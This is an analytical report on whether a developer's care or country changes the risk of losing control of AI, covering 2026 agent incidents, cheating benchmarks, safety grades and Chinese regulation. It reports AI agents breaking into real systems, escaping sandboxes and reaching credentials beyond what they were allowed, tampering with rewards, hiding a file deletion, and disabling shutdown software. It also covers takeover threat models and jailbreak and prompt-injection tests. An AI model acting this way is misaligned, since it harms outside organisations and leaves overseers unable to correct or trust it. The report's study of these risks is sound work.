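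The three models involved behaved differently. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four of its runs, it recognised that the system was real and carried on. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. It had noted in its reasoning that this would be wrong on the real internet, but it persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because it thought the 2026 date was staged. An unreleased research model broke into a company's application and stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

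Anthropic first considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also attributed them to two alignment problems. The models had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they had been willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. By then the UK AI Security Institute had reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests.

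The numbers are a poor basis for comparing how often Anthropic's and OpenAI's models misbehave, because the tests, instructions and searches differed, and OpenAI's agents involved one another in misbehavior.

Anthropic also looked for a cause. It deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments that it knew to be open to cheating, and then placed the model in simulations resembling the summer's incidents. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked outside systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and to give advice on making biological weapons in order to satisfy a grader. None of the publicly available models that Anthropic put through the same cybersecurity simulations misbehaved to the same degree. A developer anywhere could make this mistake, and Anthropic has not avoided it entirely. During a month-long freeze in April 2026 it flagged problems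 in more than 10 per cent of its production training environments, and it later found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of its monitors' warnings. But the experiment also suggests that quality control makes a real difference, so it supports the modest version of the argument better than the strong one. (How much difference a developer's care makes overall is a separate question.)

### Could such a system act across borders?

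Distance and nationality did not slow the agents in July. They moved from OpenAI's systems to another company's over the ordinary internet and collected credentials from Hugging Face machines in four regions. A model trained in Hangzhou or San Francisco could reach servers in other countries by the same route.

Getting into a foreign computer is still far from overpowering everyone. The agents ran on computers that OpenAI controlled, and many of them stopped when their runs ended on July 12. OpenAI later quarantined the main model's weights. The agents also interfered with one another and gained nothing from the attack.

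More capable agents might be much harder to stop. Amodei worried in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Such a swarm might no longer need its developer's hardware. This would still fall well short of killing everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would have the abilities to do that, but we can't test their claim with experiments on present systems.

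Even a system interested only in high scores might threaten people. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes how such motives might lead to humans losing power, though it calls the analysis inherently speculative. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a reward-seeker might eventually try to seize control of the process that assigns its reward, which would put people who wanted to correct it in its way. A system might also please its grader only to protect some other aim, and it would have no reason to keep behaving well once the grader could no longer affect that aim. It is still unclear whether reward-seeking makes a model harder to align at all. That question is the first in *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list from the same research project.

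If a system did become this powerful, living in the country that built it would protect nobody, so who built it could matter only by making such a system more or less likely. The incidents of 2026 show that the same kinds of failure occur at different companies, but they are poor evidence of how often those failures occur. The best-documented cases come from American companies that searched their records and published what they found. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. Some failures also go unnoticed. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had detected the intrusion. A developer that never searched its records might therefore have no failures to report, even if its models had behaved badly.

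## How much does a developer's care change the chance of losing control?

In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the people who build it and the societies that govern it, and that with the right choices "we can make them very small". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. However, in 2026, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, which might suggest that a developer's care hardly matters, since both companies employ many safety researchers.

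Amodei also thinks one careful company can change how others behave, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes its safety techniques so that rivals can adopt them, and its reputation attracts staff the rivals also want. When people choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. He admits that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

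Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts all this more than he argues for it. He calls the view an "operational excellence" theory of alignment. He agrees that a bad developer can make the danger much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". That would make the Race to the Top a poor trade, because Anthropic would be drawing its rivals towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and those practices still wouldn't be good enough when they got there.

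Both men accept that carelessness can raise the risk, but they disagree about how far care can lower it. Suppose a careless developer had a 95 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence and a careful one had a 50 per cent chance. Which developer built it would matter a great deal, but letting either go ahead would still be reckless. To justify building such systems, Amodei has to show that a careful developer's risk is close to zero, which is much harder than showing that care helps.

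### How a lead pays for safety

Safety work uses compute, staff and time that a developer could use to make its next model more capable. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival and discovers that its newest model cheats whenever a task is hard. Finding the faulty training environments, repairing them and training the model again would take four months. The developer could do all this and still be two months ahead. If its lead were only two months, the rival would overtake it halfway through this work. If the rival had skipped such repairs on its own model, the first system at the new level of capability would be one that was trained carelessly.

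A lead doesn't make a developer careful, though. A company with a six-month lead could use that time to get further ahead or to earn more money. The lead limits how long a developer can delay without losing its position, and its managers, or a government that can give them orders, decide how much of that delay to accept.

The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a draft plan for how a company might use a lead well. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood Research researcher who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, wrote the plan with a co-author. It assumes that a responsible company is between 1 and 12 months ahead and will accept delays that require large sacrifices. The company keeps advancing until its AI systems could take over AI research and safety research from people, then stops making them more capable. It spends most of its lead checking and improving their alignment,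 with the systems doing much of the work, and only then hands them the job of building their successors. It keeps some of the lead in reserve because those systems will also need time to work carefully.

Under the plan, the company waits before pausing because a month of delay buys more safety research when more capable systems are helping. Waiting is dangerous if the company can't reliably control those systems until the pause. It could pause earlier, but the plan's rationale is that accepting some risk of losing control at that stage would probably lower the overall risk, because it leaves more time to make the handover safe.

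If poor security lets a rival make progress mainly by stealing the leader's models and methods, the rival will slow down when the leader does, so the leader loses almost none of its lead by delaying. Once the leader has found a safety method that works, competitors might adopt it if it takes few resources, but those racing hard would refuse it if it takes many. According to the plan, those competitors would probably end up with rogue AI. A careful developer would then protect people only if it could also outpace or stop the others.

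According to the plan, a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even for this responsible company. The plan adds that real companies will probably behave much less sensibly, by pushing past the point where they should pause.

### Greenblatt's estimates

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (October 2025), Greenblatt described four situations with different levels of political will and estimated the chance of an AI takeover in each.

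| Plan | Who is willing to act | What this buys | Estimated chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through a strong international agreement that mostly ends the race | A slowdown of perhaps 10 years and a huge investment in safety | 7% |
| B | The US government, which makes a longer lead for American companies a top security priority | 1 to 3 years for safety work | 13% |
| C | The leading company, without much help from government | Much of a lead of 2 to 9 months | 20% |
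| D | Some 10 to 30 concerned employees at a leading company that doesn't take the risk very seriously | About 3 per cent of the company's compute | 45% |

On these figures, a leading company that spent a few months of its lead on safety would cut the risk by more than half compared with one that didn't. A strong international agreement would cut the remaining risk by almost two-thirds. This supports Amodei's claim that choices matter, but not his hope that a careful company can make the risk very small. Even with an agreement and a decade to work, Greenblatt expected about a 1 in 14 chance of takeover.

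These figures are one researcher's judgements and are not based on experiments. A world in which governments agreed to slow down would probably differ from ours in other helpful ways, so some of the gap between 7 and 45 per cent may have nothing to do with the extra time. The 20 per cent for Plan C is also hard to reconcile with the later draft, which makes similar assumptions but calls takeover arguably the most likely outcome. The researcher is evidently still very unsure of the number after years of thinking about it.

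Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more pessimistic about the present course. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he thinks people are more likely than not to lose control under current race conditions. He expects progress to be too fast, the systems too unfamiliar and their work too complex for people to understand. His remedy is also to gain more time. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario the group offers as a recommendation, not a forecast, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In Kokotajlo's view, a single company's care can't replace slowing the race.

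Greenblatt's Plan B centers on American companies and the US government, but the reasoning behind Plan C would apply equally to a Chinese company that had a lead and managers willing to use it to work on safety.

### Cheating rates in current models

Researchers can measure how often current agents cheat, though not how often a superintelligence would escape its developer. Cheating rates differ greatly between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

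*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) counts an agent as cheating when it tampers with the scorer, crosses a boundary it should have respected, or reaches a goal in a way that defeats the purpose. In one scenario, a user asked an agent to free space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

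InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, lists open-weight models from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst performers, along with one from the American company Nvidia.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
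| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Nvidia, Z.ai, Moonshot and others | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The best and the worst models in the table are both American. The Chinese models cheated more than the latest ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, but less than Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Someone who knew only that a model was American could therefore guess very little about how often it cheated. Two Chinese companies are also too few to represent dozens, and the poor result for Nvidia's model suggests that whatever hurt the open-weight models was not simply their country of origin. (Whether Chinese developers put less effort into safety needs other evidence.)

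Models from the same company also differ widely. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, and Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports an even larger difference between two Anthropic models, which the company tested in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off environment for running software). Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2.

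These improvements support Amodei's view. If misbehaviour were a fixed by-product of current training methods, a company could hardly cut it to less than a tenth between two versions of the same model. The figures don't show what caused the change, but extra care is a plausible explanation, since Anthropic had looked hard for faults in its training after the summer's break-ins. However, suspicion of being tested appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of other recent Claude models, and some of its good behaviour may depend on that suspicion.

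Statistical uncertainty and possible conflicts of interest are further reasons not to read the table as a ranking of how careful each company is. Faisal gives a range of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Opus 5.5, so chance could explain its order relative to some neighbours, but not its distance from Grok 4.7. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, under a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's models took the top four places.

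The ranking also changes with the danger Gray Swan tests. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions for an agent in, for example, a web page or a document. InternetUA reports that two of Google's Gemini 4 models resisted these attacks best, with a 2.3 and a 2.5 per cent chance of failing at least once in 15 different attacks. The chance was 64.7 per cent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3 per cent for an Nvidia model. A company can evidently take great care over one problem while another remains serious.

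### From cheating to losing control

According to Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the argument for taking these rates seriously is that a model that cheats when the stakes are low may do worse when they are high. Anthropic's August experiment supports this, because the model it trained on environments open to cheating went on to attack outside systems in simulations. But *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports a milder result. Its researchers trained two open-weight models, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120b, on a large set of coding tasks that rewarded cheating. Both models learned to cheat and did so in similar new situations, including a test against a strong chess program, but the habit carried over only partially. The Chinese and the American model both picked it up, as one would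 expect if the training matters more than where the company is based.

Cheating rates also depend heavily on the test. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on hacking tasks in July 2026. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, describes a larger experiment at the security company Dreadnode that used 22 models, 23 hacking tasks and three sets of instructions. With no instruction against cheating, the models cheated 33 per cent of the time. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, lowered this to 8.5 per cent. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more when instructed not to. Some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching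 the web for answers to probing the computers that ran the test.

If a few sentences of instructions can change the average rate by a factor of four, a single percentage is a poor guide to how a model will behave somewhere new. More capable models will face more unfamiliar situations, and they may cheat in ways that a test doesn't catch. In a review for MIRI, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) concludes that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, and that models may cheat more severely when stuck. A falling rate could therefore mean either that developers have fixed the problem or that the models have become better at hiding it.

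A low rate can also give false comfort when a developer runs many agents at once. If each of 1,200 agents, roughly the number that used the message board in July, independently had a 0.8 per cent chance of cheating, about 10 of them would cheat. At 50.9 per cent, about 610 would. That is a big difference if each agent does a little damage on its own. It matters much less if one agent can recruit the others, as happened in July. (The July agents faced impossible hacking tasks, so their real rate would have been much higher than on Gray Swan's ordinary ones.)

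The measurements therefore support a limited version of Amodei's claim. Some developers' models misbehave far less than others', and a developer can greatly improve its own models' behaviour. Whether this will hold for systems much more capable than people is still a matter of judgement. A developer that can't stop its agents cheating on routine work is unlikely to do better with a superintelligence, so a high rate of misbehaviour is a bad sign, though a low rate is much weaker evidence of safety.

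### Whether care survives competition

A developer's care protects people only as long as the developer accepts the disadvantages of taking it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. Critics have since treated this as proof that even a company founded on safety will yield to competitive pressure.

On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The same article reports that the organisers also cite the February decision. The signers include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and the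 center's newsletter *AISN #86* (2026) counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24. Some signers are safety researchers and others are accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, so they are unlikely to agree on what a safe company would do. The statement doesn't show that Anthropic is less careful than its rivals, and Anthropic's models cheat less than most in Gray Swan's tests.

The most careful developer has a serious argument for dropping a promise to pause. If it stops while the others carry on, less careful developers will build the most capable systems, and it will lose its influence over those systems. But every developer can reason this way. A company that will pause only if its rivals do in effect lets them decide whether it pauses. If every company takes this position, nobody pauses, even if each would prefer that everyone did.

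In June 2026 Anthropic proposed "a global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause AI development. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the company wanted the other leading laboratories to take part and to show credibly that they had slowed down, but that it gave few details. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he didn't think the proposal was genuine and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

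Amodei replies to this kind of criticism by pointing to Anthropic's record. He says the company has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the record is mixed, since Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. Anthropic's recent commitment to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have fits the idea of a Race to the Top, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, encourages similar steps across the industry. It is hard to know how much Anthropic's example influenced the accord. Letting evaluators in also requires a much smaller sacrifice than pausing, so it is weak evidence of what a company would do if safety required it to fall behind.

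Neither Amodei nor Mowshowitz wants to rely on companies' goodwill. Amodei proposes a federal law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI systems could improve themselves. The law would help careful American developers by imposing the same delays on their domestic rivals, but it wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Amodei argues that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions anyway, and Mowshowitz agrees on this point. If Greenblatt's figures are anywhere near right, it would be worth giving up even a lead of a few months to take those precautions.

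## Do Chinese developers invest less in safety than American ones?

Chinese developers publish much less about safety than the leading American companies, and outside experts give them lower safety grades. It is harder to tell whether they also invest less. No major developer in either country publishes a full account of the money, compute and staff it devotes to safety, or of how much it delays its work for safety reasons. Researchers mostly have to infer the effort from what companies disclose and how their models behave.

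Delaying a model for safety is easier to observe than other safety investments because a company may announce it. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports two recent American examples. OpenAI paused internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards. There is no well-known Chinese equivalent, though a company that says little about safety might delay a model without announcing it.

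### Counting published test results

In October 2026 the American research firm SemiAnalysis published *Beijing Will Not Pace the Frontier*, which counts how often Chinese companies release safety results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives the main figures, summarizing a Reuters report. The count covers 857 models that Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. A model counted as having a safety result only if researchers could match a published evaluation to that model.

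| What the company published | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A matching safety result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A matching safety result at any time, including those 9 | 31 | 3.6% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The remaining 13 releases presumably came with some safety information but no result for the model itself. For 22 of the 31 models that did have a result, the company published it only after launch.

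These figures measure what companies disclose, not what they spend on safety, and China Economic Review notes that the companies may have tested their models privately. The percentages are also lower because the count includes variants of the same model. The nine companies average about 95 releases each, far more than the number of major models any of them has built. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language models, for instance, came in seven sizes, each with a basic version and one trained to follow instructions. A company that released such a family and published test results only for the largest instruction-following model would score 1 out of 14, or about 7 per cent, even if none of the other models could do much harm.

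Correcting for this would raise the figures, but they would probably still be poor. If only one release in ten was a major model, and every published result was for a major model, the companies would have published results for about 36 per cent of their major models, and for only about 10 per cent by the time the models launched.

All 857 releases are Chinese, so the count can't show by itself how Chinese companies compare with American ones. A fair comparison would apply the same rule to every American release, including the many small open-weight models from Google, Meta and Nvidia, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Anthropic and OpenAI would probably do well on their major models, because they usually publish a long report of test results at launch. But American companies have also skipped or delayed such reports. In 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available weeks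 before it published a safety report, xAI released Grok 4 without one, and OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model.

SemiAnalysis also reviewed 102 texts by Chinese experts and officials. Such texts can help show whether Beijing is likely to slow AI development, the subject of the study's title, but they are poor evidence of how much a company spends on testing.

### Grades for nine companies

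The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades companies in both countries by the same standard. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. The reviewers included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Zeng Yi, who directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Each company's overall score is the average of the reviewers' assessments, where an A is worth 4.0 points and an F is worth 0.

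| Company | Country | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | United States | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | United States | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | China | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- |
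| xAI | United States | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The five American companies average 1.78 points and the three Chinese ones 0.74, a gap of about one grade. The gap between Anthropic and xAI, both American, is twice as large. The Future of Life Institute calls inadequate safety "a global problem, not a regional one" because one company from each of the three regions failed. That is fair, but four of the five American companies scored higher than every Chinese company.

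The gap is widest in testing for dangerous abilities. All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, which covers these tests and checks by outsiders. Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta and xAI on current harms, which includes standard safety tests and the protection of users' privacy. This suggests that Chinese companies put more work into everyday safety than into preventing catastrophes. Meta and xAI also failed on planning for existential risks, so the three Chinese companies were no worse than those two in that category.

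The reviewers thought Alibaba disclosed more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and they credited Z.ai with building some safety research into its products. But none of the three Chinese companies had published a full safety framework. According to the index, their ratings largely reflected China's regulations rather than their own leadership on safety, and leaving existential safety entirely to the government amounted to "complete passivity".

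The grades also depend heavily on what companies make public, so they partly repeat what SemiAnalysis found. A secretive company with a large safety team could get a worse grade than its work deserved. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey, which gave companies a chance to describe unpublished work. Neither did xAI or Mistral. Some indicators may also favour Western companies. One concerns reporting under a process set up by the G7, which China doesn't belong to.

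### How the models behave

Tests of the models themselves avoid this problem, since anyone with access to a model can test it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that a model doesn't refuse it, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. In prompt injection tests, which hide instructions in the material an agent reads, agents using the DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents using the American models.

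This is a very large difference, but CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, which also administers the American chip controls, so it has an interest in the result. DeepSeek also publishes its weights, and published weights come without the filters that a company can put around its own service. An earlier test, run by the American networking company Cisco in January 2025, suggests that this matters. Its researchers tried 50 harmful prompts on several models. All of them got through on DeepSeek's R1, and 96 per cent did on Meta's Llama 3.1, which is also an open-weight model. On two of OpenAI's closed models, the figures were 86 per cent for GPT-4o and 26 per cent for o1-preview. All these models are now well out of date.

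More recent comparisons are less complete. In July 2026, FAR.AI, an American safety research nonprofit, measured the cost of jailbreaking four frontier models, all of them American. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that two could be jailbroken for under $300 each. Gray Swan's tracker does include Chinese models. Whitehead's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026) reports that open-weight models did worst on it, so the effect of a developer's country is hard to separate from that of its release policy.

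The most detailed public test of a recent Chinese model comes from a Chinese group. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), Fangcun AI, a Beijing organisation whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026. Fangcun had no funding or special access from DeepSeek. The model did better than earlier V4 systems in several tests, including some on blackmail. But when warned that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software 39 per cent of the time. This fell to 2 per cent when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. In another task, the model stopped a different agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere. It often appeared to recognise that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in normal use.

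American models have shown the same weakness. Palisade Research, an American nonprofit, ran a similar shutdown experiment on OpenAI's o3 in 2025. The model sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow it, and in 7 of 100 runs with one. The two experiments are too different to be used to rank the models, but they do show that Fangcun's findings are not a sign of neglect peculiar to Chinese developers, and that DeepSeek's models were improving before the company had a public policy on catastrophic risk.

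These tests don't measure investment directly. A company might spend a lot on safety and get poor results because it has less experience, or get good results cheaply by copying published methods. But if Chinese companies were quietly doing as much safety work as Anthropic or OpenAI, their models would probably resist jailbreaks about as well. CAISI's results suggest that DeepSeek's models, at least, did not in 2025.

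### What Chinese law requires

A Chinese company must pass safety checks before it offers most chatbots to the public. The 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* require a security assessment of any service that could influence public opinion, and require its provider to register the algorithm with the authorities. No American federal law required anything similar at the time.

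A 2024 technical standard for the tests lists 31 risks in five groups, covering violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and answers too inaccurate or unreliable for sensitive uses. The company must write at least 2,000 test questions about these risks. Its testers then draw a sample of at least 1,000, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that it shouldn't answer. It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of another sample, made up of questions that it should answer, which prevents companies from passing with a model that refuses everything.

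Many of the releases with no public safety result therefore probably did go through tests, and the authorities may have seen the results. But most of these tests don't address catastrophic risks. The list of 31 risks doesn't include a model helping someone make a biological weapon or resisting being shut down. The 2023 rules also exempt a company that develops a model without offering it to the Chinese public, so a developer could use a dangerous system internally, for instance to do AI research, without the assessment. That is a serious omission if the main worry is loss of control, because a system could escape before its developer released it.

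American law has moved towards disclosure instead. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model they release. Some of the difference in what Chinese and American companies publish may reflect these rules. Companies that must send their results to a regulator have less need to publish them, and a requirement to publish may not lead companies to spend more on tests.

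### Commitments and frameworks

Chinese companies have also made voluntary promises. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, try to break their own models before release, protect data, be more open and study frontier risks. The commitments resembled those that companies had made at an international summit in Seoul that May, but they did not require a company to say what level of danger would make it stop. Zhipu had signed the Seoul commitments as well, which included a promise to publish a safety framework by early 2025. The Future of Life Institute found no such framework in July 2026. (Z.ai has also worked with Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, on a framework for open-weight models.)

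Researchers and standards bodies have gone into more detail. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in 2025 and have since released version 2.0. The original proposes "red lines" for dangers developers should never accept and "yellow lines" as early warnings. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, issued version 3.0 of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2026. Earlier versions had already warned that AI could escape human control. Both frameworks guide developers, but neither is legally binding.

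The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, presents itself as the Chinese counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Its existence shows official interest in AI safety, though a national association can't substitute for safety work inside each company.

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published its own risk management policy, almost two years after the Chinese commitments and five months after the Future of Life Institute had complained that DeepSeek had none. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. For each area, DeepSeek will compare a new model with those already available and place it in one of three tiers.

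| Tier | How capable the model is in that area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight models | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight models, but below the frontier | Further analysis of red lines, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Evidence of a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red lines, a written record, and committee approval |

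刘 explains that DeepSeek will test every model it plans to publish without the safeguards of its online service. DeepSeek's policy also distinguishes between a model's ability to deceive people and its tendency to do so. 数码风物志 (2026) says in *DeepSeek的AI安全红线政策，符合国内的监管要求吗？* that DeepSeek drew on version 2.0 of the Shanghai and Concordia framework. The article is labelled as AI-generated, so the connection needs better evidence, but the policy and the framework share the idea of red lines.

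The policy is a real improvement on publishing nothing. But its tiers depend on what other companies have released, not on a fixed level of danger. If a less careful company publishes a model that is better at helping with biological weapons, a DeepSeek model could drop from L2 to L1 and no longer need the committee's approval. The committee will have at least seven members, mostly from DeepSeek's own teams, including management and product. 刘 doubts whether companies will follow their own rules when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

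The same doubt applies to American companies. Anthropic was not alone in retreating from its promise to pause, since the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or cancelled theirs. The leading American companies still have more detailed frameworks and a longer record of publishing tests under them, which gives outsiders more to hold them to. (Whether those outsiders can trust a company's disclosures is a separate problem.)

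### Why might Chinese companies do less?

Chinese researchers probably do worry about catastrophe. The analyst Paul Triolo told the newsletter AI Proem that researchers at DeepSeek and Zhipu understand the dangers and, like their counterparts at Anthropic and OpenAI, are very concerned. Zeng Yi warned the United Nations Security Council in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction. Gao Wen, a prominent computer scientist who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, co-wrote a 2021 paper that attributed the dangers of highly general AI to models that people can't explain, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and the possibility that a system would develop an uncontrollable will of its own.

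Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, thinks foreigners underestimate Chinese safety work. In an essay for Time in August 2025, he wrote that the number of Chinese technical papers on frontier AI safety had more than doubled in a year. The introduction to *Chinese AI*, Cognitive Revolution's interview with Tse, describes the two countries' AI industries as similar communities with similar goals, each with its own safety researchers. Tse's organisation promotes AI safety in China, so he has some reason to emphasise progress. Even critics of Chinese companies can accept that the researchers there are worried, but those at DeepSeek may have no more power over the budget than their counterparts at xAI.

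Distance from the frontier is a more plausible explanation. If more capable models are already on sale, a company that is several months behind can tell itself that its model adds little danger. DeepSeek's tiered policy applies this reasoning by giving the lightest treatment to models below the strongest open-weight ones. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible Chinese lag at up to nine months. If this lag is the main reason, Chinese companies will probably take more care as they catch up. The timing of DeepSeek's policy fits that prediction, though one company's policy is weak evidence. Being behind can't be the whole explanation, since the index gave an F to xAI, which competes near the frontier.

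Chip shortages might also reduce safety work. Chan told a committee of the US Congress that Chinese companies, particularly start-ups, have far less compute and capital than their American rivals, partly because of export controls. They have responded by trying to get more out of each chip. A company in that position might put every spare chip into training its next model. This is a reasonable guess, but there appears to be no published evidence that any Chinese developer has cut a safety test or a research project because it lacked chips.

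The cost of testing gives some reason for doubt. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety tests in proposed American laws might cost a large company $25 million, compared with at least $25 billion to train a future frontier model. That is about a thousandth of the training cost, so cancelling the tests would free almost no compute. But the same $25 million would burden a smaller company much more. DeepSeek said the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost about $5.6 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments. If tests cost roughly the same whatever the size of the model, they would have cost more than four times as much as that run.

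Alignment research can also use far more compute than tests do. Even Greenblatt's most pessimistic plan assumes that a few concerned employees have about 3 per cent of a leading company's compute. A shortage of chips could make managers much less willing to set that much aside. But compute doesn't explain the index's grades very well. Z.ai, a start-up, scored slightly higher than Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, and xAI received a failing grade despite having some of the world's biggest AI data centres.

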